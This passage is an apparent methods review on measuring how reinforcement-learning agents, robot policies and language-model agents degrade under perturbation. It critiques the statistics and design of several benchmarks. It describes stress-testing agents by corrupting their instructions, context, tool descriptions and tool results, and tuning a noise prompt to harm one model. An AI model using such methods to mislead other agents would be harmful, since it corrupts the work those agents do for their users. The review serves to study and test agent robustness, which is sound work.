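If the clean and perturbed episodes are not paired, the experimenter draws them separately in step 3. A claim about one released agent involves only one policy, so the experimenter skips step 2.

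Leaving out step 2 is a serious error when the claim is about a training method. In the first row of the standard-error table, treating the 100 episodes as independent would give a standard error of about 3.2 instead of 5.4.

The bootstrap is also unreliable with very few seeds. Agarwal and colleagues found that its intervals were too narrow with three runs. The experimenter can instead average the differences for each policy and apply the t-multiplier to those S averages. With the first row's seed and episode variances, the t interval extends about 15 points either side, compared with about 11 for the bootstrap. With five seeds, the wider interval is safer unless the scores are heavily skewed, in which case the experimenter needs more seeds.

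Another problem is that when every run succeeds, the bootstrap can draw only successes, so its interval has no width. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) uses a Wilson interval, a standard confidence interval for proportions, which runs from 92.9% to 100% when all 50 seeds succeed.

### Measures of degradation

Researchers summarise degradation in several ways, and the choice can change which agent looks more robust. The scores in this example are invented:

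| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Score without noise | 90 | 70 |
| Score at noise 0.2 | 72 | 55 |
| Score at noise 0.4 | 10 | 50 |
| Absolute drop at noise 0.2 | 18 | 15 |
| Relative drop at noise 0.2 | 20% | 21% |
| Area under the curve, noise as standard deviation | 61 | 57.5 |
| Area under the curve, noise as variance | 51 | 55 |
| Worst tested score | 10 | 50 |

At noise 0.2, agent B has the smaller absolute drop but the larger relative drop. Agent A still scores 17 points more, which matters most when choosing an agent to use at that noise level.

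**Absolute drop** is the frozen-policy drop, in the units of the task. It tends to favour agents with low clean scores.

**Relative drop** divides the absolute drop by the clean score. It suits success rates, where zero means that the agent never succeeds, but many returns have no natural zero. Adding a bonus of 100 points to every episode would give neither agent a reason to behave differently, but it would change the relative drops to 9.5% for A and 8.8% for B, reversing their order. When returns are negative, as in the ball-throwing task, the percentage has no useful meaning. It is better to divide the average drop by the average clean score than to average the percentages for each seed, because one seed with a clean score near zero can dominate the average percentage.

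**Normalised score**, which RobustRLlib uses, puts different tasks on a common scale. Chen and colleagues set 0 on Hopper at a return of −20.27 and 100 at 3234.3, so a drop of 1,000 in return is a loss of 30.7 points. On HalfCheetah, where returns are much larger, the same drop is a loss of 8.1 points. Normalising can't change the order of the absolute drops within a task, but across tasks the reference scores act as weights. The upper reference score for Hopper comes from an expert policy, but for one of the maze tasks it is the normal score of IQL, a standard algorithm, so a 10-point loss may not be equally serious in both.

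**Area under the severity curve** averages the score over a range of severities. The calculation usually joins the tested levels with straight lines, so it can be inaccurate if performance drops suddenly between two levels. The area also depends on the severity scale. Plotting the same measurements against the variance of the noise instead of its standard deviation can change which agent has the larger area. The experimenter should choose the scale before seeing the results and publish the whole curve.

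The **worst case** is the lowest average score among the tested conditions. Because the averages are noisy, the lowest one is usually below the true average for its condition, so the experimenter should run that condition again with new episodes. For safety-critical tasks, the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also recommends reporting a tail average, such as the mean cost in the worst 5% of episodes.

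Averages that discard extreme results can hide failures in robustness tests. Agarwal and colleagues recommend the interquartile mean for summarising a few runs over many tasks. Its estimates vary less than those of the median. But if a perturbation makes a robot fall in one episode out of five and leaves the others unchanged, an interquartile mean over episodes may hardly change. Patterson and colleagues raise a similar objection to using it to remove failed runs on a single task, because the failures are part of how the algorithm performs.

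### Floors and ceilings

Once a score reaches its minimum, it can't reflect further damage. In *RL-Based Method for Benchmarking the Adversarial Resilience and Robustness*, Behzadan and Hsu (2019) trained adversaries against three policies in a pole-balancing task with a maximum score of 500. The adversary could choose when to make the policy take a wrong action. With no fixed limit on these interventions, all three policies lost between 488 and 491 points and looked equally fragile. When the adversary could intervene only five times per episode, the DQN policy lost 462.5 points, the PPO policy 268.2 and the A2C policy 224.

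Behzadan and Hsu also counted how many interventions it took to cause the near-total loss: about 7.0 for DQN, 7.7 for PPO and 8.7 for A2C. This count can distinguish between policies even when their performance has fallen to the minimum. But they appear to have tested only one policy per algorithm, so the ranking may not hold for the algorithms in general.

A score ceiling can hide differences between policies in the clean test. Suppose an episode stops after 500 steps, and without that limit one policy would balance the pole for 600 steps and another for 5,000. Both score 500. If a perturbation halves both times, the first policy scores 300 and the second still scores 500, so the same proportional loss is recorded as a drop of 200 for one and zero for the other. Longer episodes or a harder clean task would reveal the difference between the policies.

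An experimenter can avoid most of these problems by using a small pilot to choose severities at which scores are well above the floor and well below the ceiling.

### Tasks that flip by chance

On benchmarks that record only success or failure, chance alone can produce a long list of tasks that an agent completed in the clean run and failed in the perturbed run, so such a list does not show that the perturbation caused the failures. Suppose the agent has a 0.7 chance of success on every task in both conditions, and the runs are independent. The probability of clean success followed by perturbed failure is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, so on average 21% of the tasks will appear broken and another 21% will appear repaired, even though the perturbation has no effect.

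Testing only the tasks that the agent completed in the clean run makes this worse. Success then seems to fall from 100% to 70%, even though the perturbation again has no real effect.

A second clean run, with new random numbers, measures the background rate of flips. This rate can't be calculated from average success alone, because an agent that averages 0.7 might always complete the same 70% of tasks and always fail the rest, in which case no task would flip. The run at zero severity is a separate check of the perturbation code.

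Suppose that, out of 100 tasks, 30 go from success to failure under the perturbation and 12 go from failure to success, while in the second clean run 15 tasks change in each direction. The success rate drops by 30 − 12 = 18 percentage points under the perturbation. About 15 of the 30 apparent failures would probably have occurred without it, but one run per task isn't enough to tell which ones. To find out which tasks became harder, the experimenter has to run each task several times in both conditions.

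Other yes-or-no summaries are noisy for the same reason. Reveron-Fonseca also classified each agent as having "acquired" the task if its success rate passed a threshold in two consecutive tests during training. Random variation in the tests accounted for 76% of the variance in this classification between seeds. Detecting a 10-point difference would have taken about a hundred seeds, compared with ten for the success rate. A label such as "robust if the drop is under 10 points" is likely to be just as unstable for agents near the limit.

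### Choosing the best clean checkpoint

Researchers often save several versions of an agent during training, called checkpoints, and keep the one with the highest clean score. This favors checkpoints that scored well by luck, so using the same score as J(c,c) exaggerates the drop. With ten equally good checkpoints and a standard error of 5 points for each score, the selected clean score would be about 7.7 points too high on average. The perturbed score would not be inflated, so the drop would also be about 7.7 points too large.

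Reveron-Fonseca avoided this error by choosing checkpoints on 32 maps and scoring them on 64 new ones, which stayed sealed until the analysis plan was final.

The error can be larger than the differences researchers are trying to measure. In a benchmark of 26 Atari games, Agarwal and colleagues found that an algorithm called CURL had seemed better than an older one, DER, largely because CURL's developers had reported maximum scores. When both were scored the same way, DER did far better.

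Always using the final checkpoint avoids selection, but that checkpoint may be unusually good or bad. In *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning*, a typical DQN agent's score had a standard deviation of 5.1 to 21.0 points over its last 20 checkpoints, depending on the version and the task. An experimenter making a claim about such a method can test several late checkpoints from each seed in both conditions and average their drops in score. If the claim is about a released agent, only the released checkpoint matters.

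### Testing many perturbations

If an experimenter tests 20 harmless perturbations, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64% when the tests are independent. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, so each p-value has to be at or below 0.25%. The matching confidence intervals are about 54% wider. Holm's correction gives the same protection but can detect more real effects. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/20, the next smallest with 0.05/19, and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold.

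The tests aren't fully independent if all 20 drops are measured against the same clean run. A lucky clean score makes every perturbation look more harmful, and correcting for multiple tests doesn't remove that shared error. Running extra clean episodes reduces it.

The experimenter can also name one or two main perturbations in advance and treat the rest as exploratory. A surprising exploratory result needs retesting on new episodes before anyone relies on it.

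### Claims of no effect

A drop that is not statistically significant is weak evidence of robustness, because a small or noisy experiment can easily miss a large drop. A claim of "no effect" needs an equivalence test. Before seeing the results, the experimenter chooses a margin, the largest change that would be too small to matter in practice. They then test whether the data rule out a larger change in either direction. With a 5% error rate for each side, the test supports the claim when the whole 90% confidence interval for the change lies between minus and plus the margin.

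With a margin of 5 points, the same measured drop of 2 points can support three different conclusions, depending on its standard error:

| Standard error | 95% interval | 90% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −5.8 to 9.8 | −4.6 to 8.6 | The drop may be zero, or large enough to matter |
| 1.5 | −0.9 to 4.9 | −0.5 to 4.5 | Any change is too small to matter |
| 0.5 | 1.0 to 3.0 | 1.2 to 2.8 | There is a real drop, but it is too small to matter |

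These intervals assume many seeds. With only a few, the experimenter should use the t-multiplier. If only harm matters, the experimenter need only check that the upper end of the 90% interval is below 5.

Equivalence tests can require a lot of data. If the true drop is zero, the standard error has to be about 1.7 points for an 80% chance of passing with this margin. In the pairing example, where the drop had a variance of 40 across policies and 900 across episode pairs, five seeds would give a standard error of 2.8 points even with unlimited episodes. Twenty seeds with 100 episode pairs each would reduce it to 1.6.

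An agent that fails every task in both conditions also passes an equivalence test, so the experimenter should choose a margin that is small compared with the clean score.

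## Applying the design to pretrained robot policies and language-model agents

The design works best when the experimenter controls the agent's training, or at least knows what that training contained. Many agents now start from a pretrained model, a network that a developer has already trained on a large collection of text, images or robot recordings. A smaller second round of training, called fine-tuning, may then adapt the model to particular tasks. An outside experimenter can still freeze such an agent, perturb its test environment and measure the drop in performance, but may not know what the agent was trained on.

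### When the training data are unknown

For a simulated walker trained on a normal floor, the training condition c in J(c,p) is easy to specify. For a commercial language model, only the developer could specify it. The developer may have trained the model on garbled requests and failing tools, and ordinary internet text also contains many typing errors.

The drop still measures the effect of the perturbation on that agent, which may be all that a company choosing an agent needs. It doesn't show why one agent is more robust than another. If one model loses 5% of its score and another loses 40%, the first may be better at noticing errors in general, or it may have been trained on similar errors.

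The agent may also have seen the benchmark's clean tasks or their solutions in training. This was not a problem in the walker experiments, because the clean environment was supposed to be the one the agent knew. But a public benchmark is usually supposed to represent tasks the agent has never seen, so prior exposure makes the agent's clean score too high. A perturbation that stops the agent recognising the tasks will remove some of that advantage, and the drop in score will then include a loss of familiarity.

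Familiarity with a task can also hide a drop in performance. An agent that remembers the answer to a question doesn't need its search tool, so corrupting the search results will hardly affect it.

An experimenter can control for this with fresh unperturbed tasks of matched difficulty, and should apply the same perturbation to those too. These scores are invented:

| | Clean | Perturbed | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
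| Public tasks | 80 | 55 | 25 |
| Fresh tasks | 68 | 52 | 16 |
| Advantage from familiarity | 12 | 3 | 9 |

Familiarity raised the score by 12 points in the clean test and by 3 in the perturbed one, so 9 of the 25 points lost on the public tasks were lost because familiarity helped less under perturbation. If the experimenter could run the fresh tasks only in the clean environment, they would know the 12-point benefit but not the 3-point one. Assuming that familiarity never lowers a perturbed score, they could still conclude that the drop on fresh tasks would be at least 25 − 12 = 13 points.

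Matching the difficulty is the hard part. The best time is when the benchmark's developers write the tasks, because they can keep a random sample private. For an existing benchmark, new writers can follow the original instructions, and the experimenter can run the old and new tasks on a model whose training ended before the benchmark came out. If that model does equally well on both, the difficulty is probably similar. The new tasks also have to stay out of later training data, which is difficult once an experimenter has sent them to a model developer's servers.

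### Robot policies tested on the tasks they practised

Outsiders often know more about how vision-language-action models were trained, because developers tend to publish the fine-tuning data even when the pretraining data are obscure. *LIBERO-MOR* tests seven released policies on 40 tasks from LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks for a robot arm. All seven had already been adapted to LIBERO, so the clean test measures performance on a familiar benchmark. The experimenters added the perturbations only at evaluation, but readers would still have to check whether each developer had fine-tuned on altered images.

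Every policy attempted each task from five starting set-ups, once without perturbation and once under each of 22 perturbations at each of three severities. This gave 200 clean and 13,200 perturbed episodes per policy. Across these episodes, success fell from 79–97% in the clean test to 39.68–62.68% under perturbation.

Those drops may be too large, because even the mildest perturbations lowered success rates far more than they should. π0.5 succeeded in 97.0% of clean episodes, but in only 74.5% when the experimenters compressed its camera images at JPEG quality 90, a change that a person would barely notice. Its success rate was 72.5% with a blur of half a pixel, 74.0% with slightly different lighting, and 76.0% with errors of about half a degree in its joint readings. Compression at quality 90 lowered the success rates of six of the policies by between 22.5 and 34 percentage points each.

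It would be surprising if such different and slight changes all lowered π0.5's score by 21 to 25 points. More likely, something else differed between the clean and perturbed runs, perhaps the effect of the time limit. The benchmark allows 220 steps per episode, and a quarter of its tasks come from LIBERO-Long. If the long tasks ran out of time only in the perturbed runs, a policy that the perturbation didn't affect would score about 75%. This is a guess, and π0.5's score of 93.0% with five extra objects on the table counts against it. A run at zero severity would show whether the perturbation code was at fault, but *LIBERO-MOR* doesn't report one. If about 22 of π0.5's 34 lost points came from such a fault, the perturbations themselves would account for only about 12.

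Comparisons between policies under the same perturbation are safer, since any fault in the code probably affected them all. They also give a lower limit on the growth in a policy's shortfall, calculated as before with 100% as the highest possible clean score. These are four results at the strongest severity, assuming that the policies had the same cameras and sensors:

| Perturbation | Policy | Clean | Perturbed | Another policy, perturbed | Growth in the shortfall, at least |
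|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy motion blur | π0.5 | 97.0 | 0.5 | 64.5 (TBD-VLA) | 61.0 |
| Robot's own position readings set to zero | TBD-VLA | 95.5 | 0.5 | 70.5 (π0.5) | 65.5 |
| Three distracting clauses in the instruction | OpenVLA-OFT | 92.5 | 0.0 | 71.0 (π0.5) | 63.5 |
| 40% of the image covered | OpenVLA-OFT | 92.5 | 7.5 | 21.5 (π0.5) | 6.5 |

The blurred images still contained enough information for TBD-VLA to complete most of the tasks, so most of π0.5's drop in success on them was avoidable. TBD-VLA failed almost completely without position readings, which π0.5 hardly needed. No policy did well with a covered image, so the same calculation is little help in judging how much of that loss was avoidable. Covering the image was the most damaging perturbation on average, and it may have hidden information that any policy would need.

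At the mildest level of distraction, a single extra clause reduced OpenVLA-OFT's success to 0.5%, even though the original instruction was still there. Fine-tuning on a small set of fixed sentences might cause this, and an experimenter could test that by adding varied wording to the fine-tuning data.

Another perturbation removes details from the instruction while the success check stays the same. This can lower the highest success rate a policy can achieve. For example, three of the LIBERO tasks are to put a bowl on a plate, on a stove or on top of a cabinet, and the instruction "put the bowl" doesn't specify which. When the chance of removing each detail rose from 25% to 92%, π0.5's success rate went from 60.5% to 64.0%, and OpenVLA-OFT's from 59.5% to 61.0%, even though removing more details should lower success.

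The policies may have barely used those words. If a kitchen appeared in fine-tuning with only one task, a policy could recognise the kitchen and carry out the task without using the instruction. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* found that some policies made nearly the same movements when the instruction was meaningless. A new task in a familiar kitchen would be a good test, because recognising the kitchen would no longer help.

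The robot policies also seem to cope better with changed physics than with changed images. In RobustRLlib, a fine-tuned robot policy kept 95% of its normal score when gravity changed and 33% when the images were blurred. In *LIBERO-MOR*, the seven policies kept an average of 69.7% of their clean success when objects had a different mass and friction, and 45.9% under motion blur. The sizes of the physical and visual changes can't be compared on a common scale, so these results don't show that the policies are more sensitive to image changes in general. The arm's low-level motor controller may also correct for some physical changes before they affect the policy.

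### Editing what a language-model agent reads

A language-model agent learns about its task mostly from text, and someone can alter that text in many places. *AgentPerturb*, published in October 2026, separates four of them: the user's request, the written procedures for the job, the context carried over from earlier conversation, and the descriptions of the available tools. It then alters each in three ways, which gives the 12 families of perturbation. Its examples come from a programming task:

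| Target | Missing | Redundant | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | omit how long to keep stored data | add an earlier, unrelated request | name a different branch of the code |
| Procedure | omit a required approval | leave an obsolete workflow beside the current one | put merging before testing |
| Context | omit the error report needed for diagnosis | add discussion of another project | link a setting to the wrong module |
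| Tool description | hide a required input | list several names for one operation | write "search-code" for "search_code" |

The tasks come from two existing benchmarks, APEX-Agents, which contains professional work in banking, consulting and corporate law, and Toolathlon, which contains long jobs across several software applications. A language model writes each edit, and a second model checks it. Ten models each attempted 25 tasks from each benchmark, once clean and once under every perturbation family, so each model had 25 clean and 300 perturbed runs per benchmark.

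The table gives five of the models and the average for all ten. APEX-Agents awards partial credit, while Toolathlon records only success or failure.

| Model | APEX-Agents, clean | Perturbed | Relative loss | Toolathlon, clean | Perturbed | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 85.5 | 80.6 | 5.7% | 34.0 | 29.7 | 12.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 81.0 | 68.2 | 15.8% | 32.0 | 28.3 | 11.6% |
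| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 88.0 | 47.0 | 46.6% | 28.0 | 21.4 | 23.6% |
| Kimi-K3 | 40.0 | 39.0 | 2.5% | 32.0 | 23.0 | 28.1% |
| GLM-5.2 | 72.0 | 52.3 | 27.4% | 16.0 | 7.1 | 55.6% |
| All ten | 70.3 | 55.0 | 21.8% | 25.0 | 18.4 | 26.4% |

The 21.8% drop on APEX-Agents and the 26.4% drop on Toolathlon are relative declines in the ten models' average score. If we instead average each model's relative loss, the Toolathlon figure is 29.9%. In points, the drop is larger on APEX-Agents (15.3) than on Toolathlon (6.6).

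All ten models lost performance on both benchmarks, which is good evidence that the edits do harm overall. The figures for single models are much less certain, because each clean score comes from one attempt at 25 tasks. GLM-5.2 solved four Toolathlon tasks in its clean run. If it had solved two, its relative loss would have been 11% instead of 55.6%. Each model's drops for all 12 families are also measured against the same clean run, so any luck in that run affects all 12.

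The Toolathlon tasks in *AgentPerturb* are not a random sample either, because it uses only the 25 of 79 for which the clean run and all 12 perturbed runs finished within its computing budget. If perturbations sometimes sent agents into long loops, this rule could have removed the tasks where that happened most.

Every model also ran in Codex CLI, OpenAI's software for connecting a model to its tools. This removes one difference between the models, but GPT-5.6-Sol, also from OpenAI, may have had more training with it. Repeating some of the runs with other software would show whether GPT-5.6-Sol's small losses depend on using Codex CLI.

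Capability was a poor predictor of robustness. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Flash are one point apart on the capability index that *AgentPerturb* uses, but on APEX-Agents, Pro lost 4.4% of its score and Flash lost 46.6%. Across all ten models, the correlations between capability and robustness on the two benchmarks were positive but weak, and neither was statistically significant.

One model, Hunyuan-3-High, also used 73% more tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) on average in successful perturbed runs than in successful clean ones. The median hardly changed, so a few very long runs explain the increase. A company that pays by the token might care about this even if the success rate doesn't fall.

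### Whether the edited task can still be solved

The model that checks each edit has to confirm that only one target changed, the goal is the same, some route to the right answer remains and the task still runs. These checks are sensible, but a model's judgment that a task is solvable doesn't demonstrate that it is. Some of the published examples also look doubtful. If an edit changes the user's request from the "main" branch to the "release" branch, an agent that uses "release" has done what the user asked. The checking rules should reject such an edit because it changes the correct answer.

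The experiment already contains better evidence of whether the edited tasks are solvable. Ten models attempted the same edited tasks, so any task that at least one of them completed is probably solvable. A person with the same files and tools could attempt the rest, but would probably fail some of them too, since no model solved more than 34% of even the clean Toolathlon tasks.

Missing information needs a different rule. For these cases, *AgentPerturb* changes the protocol so that the agent has to ask for the missing fact, and a simulated user then supplies it. In one task, the agent has to work out the value that an acquisition adds to a company, in millions of dollars:

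(17.1 − 4.5) × 466 = 5,871.6.

The edit removed the buyer's own valuation multiple, 17.1, from the notes carried over from an earlier conversation. The number still appeared twice in a slide deck that the agent could read, but the agent neither asked for it nor looked for it. It answered 4.5 × 466 = 2,097.0, which is the purchase price.

Here an agent can succeed in the clean run without asking anything, but in the perturbed run it has to notice that something is missing, decide to interrupt the user and ask the right question. A drop in performance may therefore reflect the agent's willingness to ask, which depends partly on its instructions. An agent set up to work overnight without supervision, for example, may have good reason not to wait for an answer.

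It is also unclear whether an agent that found the 17.1 in the deck would pass. The changed protocol requires the agent to ask a question, but *AgentPerturb* uses the benchmark's own grader in both conditions, and that grader checks the final answer. An agent that recovers the fact by itself should surely pass.

The best achievable score also depends on whether the agent can ask the user questions. Removing a fact hardly lowers that score if the user will answer, but does lower it if the user won't and the fact appears nowhere else. An experimenter should therefore make the simulated user available in the clean runs as well, state in the instructions that the agent may ask, count unnecessary questions, and report the missing-information results in their own column. This matters most on Toolathlon, where removing information from the user's request did far more damage than any of the other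 11 perturbation families in the five models with complete results.

The context edits need another control. APEX-Agents has no earlier conversations, so a language model generates one and then alters it. If the clean runs contained no conversation, the drop in performance combines the effects of adding a conversation and altering it. A run with the unaltered conversation would separate the two, much as a run at zero severity does for a robot.

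### An audit of 30 failures

*AgentPerturb* examines the full records of 30 runs in which DeepSeek-V4-Flash failed an edited task after succeeding at the clean one. In 27 of them, the agent never remarked that anything might be wrong. In two, it briefly expressed doubt. In the last, it clearly identified a problem but stopped work without asking the user or checking the source. The agent did not suspect in any of the 30 runs that its instructions, context or tools had been altered. The most common first error, in 13 runs, was to accept a corrupted value and carry it into the answer.

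This describes the failures but can't show that noticing the problem would have helped, because the researchers didn't read any successful perturbed runs. If agents expressed no doubt in those either, doubt wouldn't distinguish success from failure. Reading failed clean runs would also help, since agents may be just as confident when they fail an ordinary task.

Some of these failures may also be due to chance variation between runs. DeepSeek-V4-Flash solved seven of the 25 Toolathlon tasks in its clean run. The audit found 20 failures among the 84 edited versions of those seven tasks, which leaves 64 successes. Its perturbed score of 21.4% over about 300 runs also comes to 64 successes. So it apparently solved about 76% of the edited versions of those seven tasks and none of the edited versions of the other 18.

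If the edits had no effect and the model always had a 76% chance of solving each of the seven, it would solve all seven in a single clean run about 15% of the time. That is too often to rule out chance for this model on this benchmark. A second clean run would have taken 25 more episodes and made the result much clearer.

Chance can't explain the same model's 41-point drop on APEX-Agents, but the audit includes only ten failures from that benchmark. A 41-point drop over 300 runs is equivalent to 123 runs going from full credit to none. Most of the loss must therefore have come from runs that the audit didn't count as going from success to failure, perhaps because they still earned partial credit. The ten failures in the audit may not be typical.

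*AgentPerturb* suggests that silent errors do the most harm. For Hunyuan-3-High, making a tool's description false lowered success by 21.1 points, while adding a fake tool lowered it by 4.3 and removing a real one by 5.3. A missing tool causes an error message, but a false description gives the agent no such warning. This explanation is plausible, though the drops are net losses of only four successes in 19 runs, one in 23 and one in 19, respectively.

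### Noise from users and tools

*AgentNoiseBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) perturbs the conversation as it happens. Its user noise includes vague, contradictory and irrelevant requests. Its tool noise alters the results that tools return, with failed calls, incomplete data and false facts. *AgentPerturb* edits only tool descriptions, so an agent could do well on one benchmark and badly on the other.

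A language model generates the noise from a written prompt. Wang and colleagues repeatedly revised that prompt to harm one agent, OpenAI's o3, as much as possible while keeping the tasks solvable. They then froze the prompt and used it for all 24 models. Because this adversary was fitted only to o3, it may miss weaknesses in the other agents.

On τ²-Bench, a set of customer-service tasks, o3's success rate fell from 0.70 to 0.57 under tool noise, the smallest drop of any model. GPT-4.1's fell from 0.56 to 0.30. Either o3 was unusually robust, or the search for a harmful prompt had limited success.

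Wang and colleagues report an average loss of 20.8% and conclude that agents are more sensitive to tool noise than to user noise. Their results support this strongly on τ²-Bench, where tool noise lowered scores by an average of about 22 points and user noise by about 7. On VitaBench, which covers food delivery, shops and travel, the average drops were nearly equal, at about 10 and 8 points.

Failed tool calls did the most damage of the tool-noise types. How much of that damage was avoidable depends on whether a second attempt would have worked. If it would, an agent that retries can finish the task, and the best achievable performance hardly changes. But if the only tool that can issue a refund stops working permanently, no agent can issue the refund. An agent can likewise catch false facts only if it has something to check them against.

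In the airline tasks, one kind of user noise consists of questions that test the limits of the agent's knowledge. Each of the 16 models listed for these tasks has exactly the same score with this noise as without it, and the scores range from 50.0% to 89.6%. The noise may never have taken effect, or someone may have copied the clean scores into the wrong column. In the delivery tasks, o3's success rate rose from 39.0% to 56.0% when users added irrelevant information. It's hard to see why that would help so much, so the scores for single noise types are probably quite uncertain.

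The benchmark also tests agents on HotpotQA, a public set of questions from 2018, and a similar set called 2WikiMultiHopQA. Language models may well have seen both in training. The average loss on these two sets was 16.8%, lower than on τ²-Bench or VitaBench. Remembered answers could explain some of the difference, since an agent that already knows the answer can ignore a corrupted search result. Testing the agents on newly written questions would show whether this is the case.

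### Agents retrained with noise

None of these benchmarks retrains the agents, so none can compare clean and perturbed training. *Learning to Act under Noise* (May 2026) does retrain its agents. Its method, NoisyAgent, further trains two pretrained models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, by reinforcement learning. "Clean-trained" here describes only this last round of training, because nobody outside the developer can be sure what the earlier training contained.

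The best comparison is with GSPO, a reinforcement-learning method in which the model attempts each task many times and learns from how each attempt compares with the others. NoisyAgent uses the same loss function but adds noise to some attempts. The clean test uses τ²-Bench and VitaBench, and the noisy test uses the *AgentNoiseBench* versions of them. Averaged equally over the six kinds of task, the success rates are:

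| Model | Training | Clean test | Noisy test | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Clean (GSPO) | 28.63 | 22.08 | 6.55 |
| Qwen3-8B | With noise (NoisyAgent) | 29.94 | 25.88 | 4.06 |
| Qwen3-32B | Clean (GSPO) | 35.94 | 27.45 | 8.49 |
| Qwen3-32B | With noise (NoisyAgent) | 37.70 | 32.15 | 5.55 |

In the noisy test, the agents trained with noise scored higher than the clean-trained agents, by 3.8 points for the smaller model and 4.7 for the larger. At least that much of the clean-trained agents' shortfall was therefore avoidable. The noise-trained agents also scored 1.3 and 1.8 points higher in the clean test, so part of their advantage does not depend on noise at test time. Subtracting this general improvement gives an interaction of 2.5 points for the smaller model and 2.9 for the larger.

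We can't tell from these figures how much of the drop was growth in the shortfall. The clean-trained agents fail most of the clean tasks, so they may already be far below the clean ceiling, and the lower limit that worked for the robot policies is negative here.

The paper reports four test runs per agent but no repeated training runs, so one lucky training seed could in principle explain the result. The researchers also trained agents on clean tasks with two other methods, GRPO and DAPO, and the results provide some indirect evidence against this explanation. In the noisy test, the three clean-trained Qwen3-8B agents averaged between 20.9 and 22.1, against 25.9 for NoisyAgent, and the three clean-trained Qwen3-32B agents averaged between 27.0 and 27.5, against 32.1. NoisyAgent's lead is much larger than the differences among the clean-trained agents. Its leads in the clean test are smaller,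 and a few more training seeds would make them more convincing.

The two kinds of training differed in more than noise. NoisyAgent starts with clean attempts and adds noise gradually, increasing it once the success rates of the clean and noisy attempts are within five percentage points of each other. At most half of the attempts are noisy. NoisyAgent also compares clean attempts only with other clean attempts, and noisy ones only with noisy ones, so that a clean success doesn't look well above average just because it was easier. That would happen in a single pool if, for example, 90% of the clean attempts at a task succeeded and 20% of the noisy ones did.

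The researchers removed some of these features one at a time, for the smaller model on the delivery tasks:

| Training | Clean test | Noisy test |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the pretrained model | 13.75 | 11.75 |
| Clean attempts only | 21.25 | 16.00 |
| Noise in every attempt | 14.75 | 13.25 |
| Clean and noisy attempts, fixed difficulty | 21.50 | 20.00 |
| Full method | 22.25 | 21.50 |

The agent trained with noise in every attempt is the true matched agent, but it did worse than the clean-trained agent even in the noisy test, with a mismatch gap of −2.75 points. The mixture-trained agents did best. Gradually increasing the difficulty added only 1.5 points in the noisy test, so most of their gain came from the mixture.

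The table doesn't test the separate groups. NoisyAgent may also have had more usable experience from the same number of attempts, which could explain why it improved in the clean test too. When every attempt at a task gets the same reward, the training has nothing to compare, so the researchers discard those attempts. Noise makes an easy task harder, so some attempts fail and the agent can learn from the task again. To check this explanation, an experimenter could give the clean-trained agents harder clean tasks until they had as many usable attempts as NoisyAgent.

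*Learning to Act under Noise* is also unclear about its training tasks. The main text describes newly generated tasks, while the appendix describes tasks from τ²-Bench and VitaBench, the benchmarks used in the tests. If the appendix is right, both groups of agents were trained on tasks from the test benchmarks. The comparison between the groups would still be fair, but their scores might not carry over to new tasks.

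One group was certainly familiar with the noise. NoisyAgent trains agents with vague, contradictory and irrelevant requests and with failed, incomplete and misleading tool results, nearly the same list that Wang and colleagues use in the test. Several researchers worked on both papers. Because the noise is so similar, the NoisyAgent-trained agents are a good comparison for this noise but weak evidence of robustness to other kinds. *AgentPerturb* includes false tool descriptions and altered procedures, which were not part of NoisyAgent's training noise. Running both groups on these would show whether the NoisyAgent-trained group had learned to deal with unreliable information more generally.
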